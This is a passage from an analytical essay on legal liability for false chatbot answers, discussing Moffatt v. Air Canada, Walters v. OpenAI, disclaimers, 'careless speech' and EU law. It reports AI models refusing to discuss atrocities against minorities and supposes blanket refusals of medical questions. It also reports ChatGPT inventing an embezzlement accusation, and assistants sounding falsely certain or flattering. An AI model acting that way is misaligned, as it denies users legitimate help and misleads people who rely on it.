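The decision is weak as a precedent. Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, in a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* to a mailing list on the law of obligations. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers did not specify what reasonable care would have involved. The result still seems fair, because the airline wrote the refund rules and could have tested the chatbot with a few obvious questions about them before letting customers rely on its answers.

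A restaurant that offers a chatbot to answer questions about its menu should do at least as much, since a wrong answer may endanger a customer's health, not just cost them an air fare. The model's developer can't be expected to know what is in the curry. But it can tell the restaurant how often the model answers without checking the ingredient list, and it would be careless to sell the model for this purpose without finding out.

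### A journalist who didn't believe the answer

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, the radio host Mark Walters sued over a false statement that ChatGPT made to a user, the journalist Frederick Riehl. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary, Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. It accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it replied that it couldn't open documents on the internet. After he tried several more times, it produced a false summary in which the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from the group. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was untrue.

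Walters sued for defamation, and the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it met the stricter test for public figures, which requires knowledge that a statement is false or awareness that it is likely to be.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss.

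The warnings mattered to the first ground and counted in OpenAI's favour on the second. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes the company as going further before the ruling, by suggesting that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really count as fact. This is a poor argument because, even if chance partly determines a model's words, the reader sees a plain statement that a lawsuit accuses a man of embezzlement, with no indication of how likely it is to be true.

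Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make things up. The court replied that no case treats a publisher as negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Otherwise a developer would be liable for every error, however careful it had been. This seems right, and it fits the hospital example, but it protects only developers who have taken care.

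OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters offered no contrary evidence. Goldman, who is scathing about the lawsuit, notes that OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard. A company can lead its industry and still omit an easy precaution, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o a few weeks before the ruling.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, whereas Riehl didn't believe it and Walters lost nothing. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) calls *Walters* one of the most significant decisions on defamation by AI. Tedone thinks a claimant would have difficulty on similar facts in England too, because claimants there must show serious harm to their reputation. Harder cases will involve people who believe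 a false answer and spread it.

### Does a general warning work?

Most developers warn users that their assistants make mistakes. According to the think tank AEI, OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat the output as their only source of truth. If such a warning is enough, misled users have little to complain about. Walters argued that it isn't enough. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by saying it may not be true.

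The ruling gives general warnings less support than it appears to. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and he already knew something about the lawsuit. ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed. These warnings were about what he was asking, like "I think so, but read the label". A diner who opens a restaurant's chatbot for the first time has had no such experience, and may never have seen the developer's terms.

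A general warning is weak because it is the same for every answer. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are wrong. If all 100 carry the same notice, a user who wants to catch the errors must check every answer, or ten for each error. If the assistant instead expresses doubt about 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones, the user can check only those 20, or two and a half for each error found. The user will miss the other two errors, but people who ought to check 100 answers usually check none.

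The product's tone may also undermine the warning. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compares developers' advertising with their disclaimers. Microsoft invited people to ask Bing a question and "get an actual answer", while warning that its responses might sound convincing but be incomplete or wrong. Google told Gemini users to verify answers with a special button, then added that the button could also make mistakes. These notices date from 2023 and 2024, and the products have changed, but the same conflict can still easily arise. If an assistant says "Great question! No, there's no peanut oil in the curry", its fluent, friendly answer may make the user less likely to heed the small print below it.

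A small-print warning that an assistant can make mistakes would probably often fail to stop users from relying on its answers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labeling advice as "AI" reduced people's trust in it but not its influence on them. This evidence is only indirect, because the label did not warn about mistakes.

Tedone thinks that courts may give disclaimers less weight as people come to trust AI more. Courts should probably also consider what the developer has done to earn that trust. A developer that trains its assistant to sound certain and then relies on a notice that it may be wrong is asking users to ignore the impression it worked to create. The notice still gives a careful user a reason to look elsewhere before doing anything drastic. AEI adds that the *Walters* ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' flaws. Courts would encourage more useful openness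 by giving more weight to warnings about particular answers.

### Careless speech

Lawsuits deal with one false answer at a time. Wachter and colleagues are more concerned about a large number of slightly faulty answers. They define careless speech as text that a language model generates in response to a factual question, that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of these faults:

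- It contains false or invented statements.
- It relies on one viewpoint where others are well established.
- It is accurate but leaves out vital context.
- It gives no sign of uncertainty where there should be some.
- It cites no sources.
- It gives references that are not based on the works they cite.
- It summarises a source inaccurately.

They attribute the carelessness to providers' decisions about how to build the model, and don't mean that the model itself ought to have cared. They also don't regard the model's output as purely bullshit, because providers train models partly to be accurate.

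The definition of careless speech covers more than negligent assertion. If someone asks for the capital of France and an assistant replies "Paris" without a source, the answer seems to count as careless speech, though nobody has been careless in the ordinary sense. The category is more useful for the errors that worry Wachter and colleagues most, the subtle ones that only an expert would notice.

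The immediate harm is that a user forms a false belief, but another harm builds up over time and affects everyone. Models tend to repeat whatever appears most often in their training text, so majority accounts of history may crowd out minority ones. Developers' safety restrictions can make this worse if a model refuses to discuss atrocities against a minority. New models also learn partly from text that older ones wrote, so they can repeat the older models' errors and omissions.

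Wachter and colleagues admit that these effects are hard to measure, and their examples of faulty answers come from 2023. Newer models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, can express uncertainty much more readily. It is also unclear whom the cumulative harm wrongs. Each user may lose very little, and the people who lose most may be those whose history disappears from the answers, whether or not they use an assistant. Like Clifford's wrong "towards Man", this harm gives the public a reason to regulate providers but gives any one user little ground for personal complaint.

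Wachter and colleagues therefore propose that providers have a legal duty to minimise careless speech. According to the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, providers would have to put truthfulness ahead of persuasiveness, helpfulness and profit. They would also have to disclose their training data and their models' limitations, explain how they fine-tune models, and build in fact-checking and confidence scores.

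### What European law covers

Wachter and colleagues found few duties to tell the truth in European Union law, and those mostly apply to particular professions or public bodies. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, but people cannot tell from this whether its answers are true.

They also examined drafts of two directives on liability. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for some victims to prove that a company was at fault, but in February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new Product Liability Directive became law. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was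 negligent. The table applies this directive to losses that an assistant's answer might cause.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Illness after eating the curry | Yes, if a defect in the software caused it |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, on the same condition |
| Damage to private property, or loss of private data | Yes, on the same condition |
| An air fare like Moffatt's | No |
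| A false belief with no further effects | No |

Even the first row is uncertain, because under the directive's preamble information is not a product. A court might have to decide whether a false answer is a defect in the software or merely bad information. People who lose only money must still rely on national law. As Wachter and colleagues predicted, the directive does not cover careless speech as such.

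They found a more promising model in a German case. When people typed a company chairman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology", though he had no connection with either. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the suggestions infringed his rights. It knew that they came from other people's searches and not from any claim by Google about the facts, but users still expected them to have something to do with the man. The court did not require Google to screen every suggestion in advance, but once someone reported a violation, Google had to prevent similar ones in future.

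A rule like this would suit some errors by assistants. A developer can't foresee every false answer, but once a user reports one, the developer is in the same position as the woman who belatedly notices the bottle of peanut oil. But the rule does little for the first person the answer harms, and many people who receive a subtly false answer will never know there is anything to report.

### Usefulness and free expression

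One objection to stricter duties is that cautious assistants are less useful. If a developer had to pay for every error, it might train its assistant to refuse all medical questions, and someone who can't afford a doctor would lose a source of help that is usually right. Answers are also less useful if every one is full of qualifications. This is a good reason not to make developers liable for all errors, but a weaker reason against requiring an assistant to express doubt when its grounds are poor, since a poorly grounded answer is more useful if it sounds doubtful than if it sounds certain. Restricting flattery would also do little to make assistants less useful, though some users would miss it.

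A legal duty of truth might also threaten free expression. Someone must decide what counts as true, and a company that fears fines may have its assistant avoid any subject on which officials hold strong views. Brent Mittelstadt, a proponent of the duty, warns in the University of Oxford article that a few large companies are already gaining the power to decide which topics are off limits and "ultimately what is true". Wachter and colleagues reply that no public or private body should be the sole judge of truth, and that developers should align their models with truth through open, democratic processes.

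This reply is easier to accept for some parts of their definition than for others. A regulator can check whether an assistant invents references or whether its expressed confidence matches its record without taking a position on any political dispute, but it would have to take one to decide whether an answer about a contested war gave enough space to each side. A narrower duty, covering the grounds for an assistant's answers and how confidently it presents them, would meet much of the objection. It would also be closer to the care the guest could have asked of the woman at the potluck.
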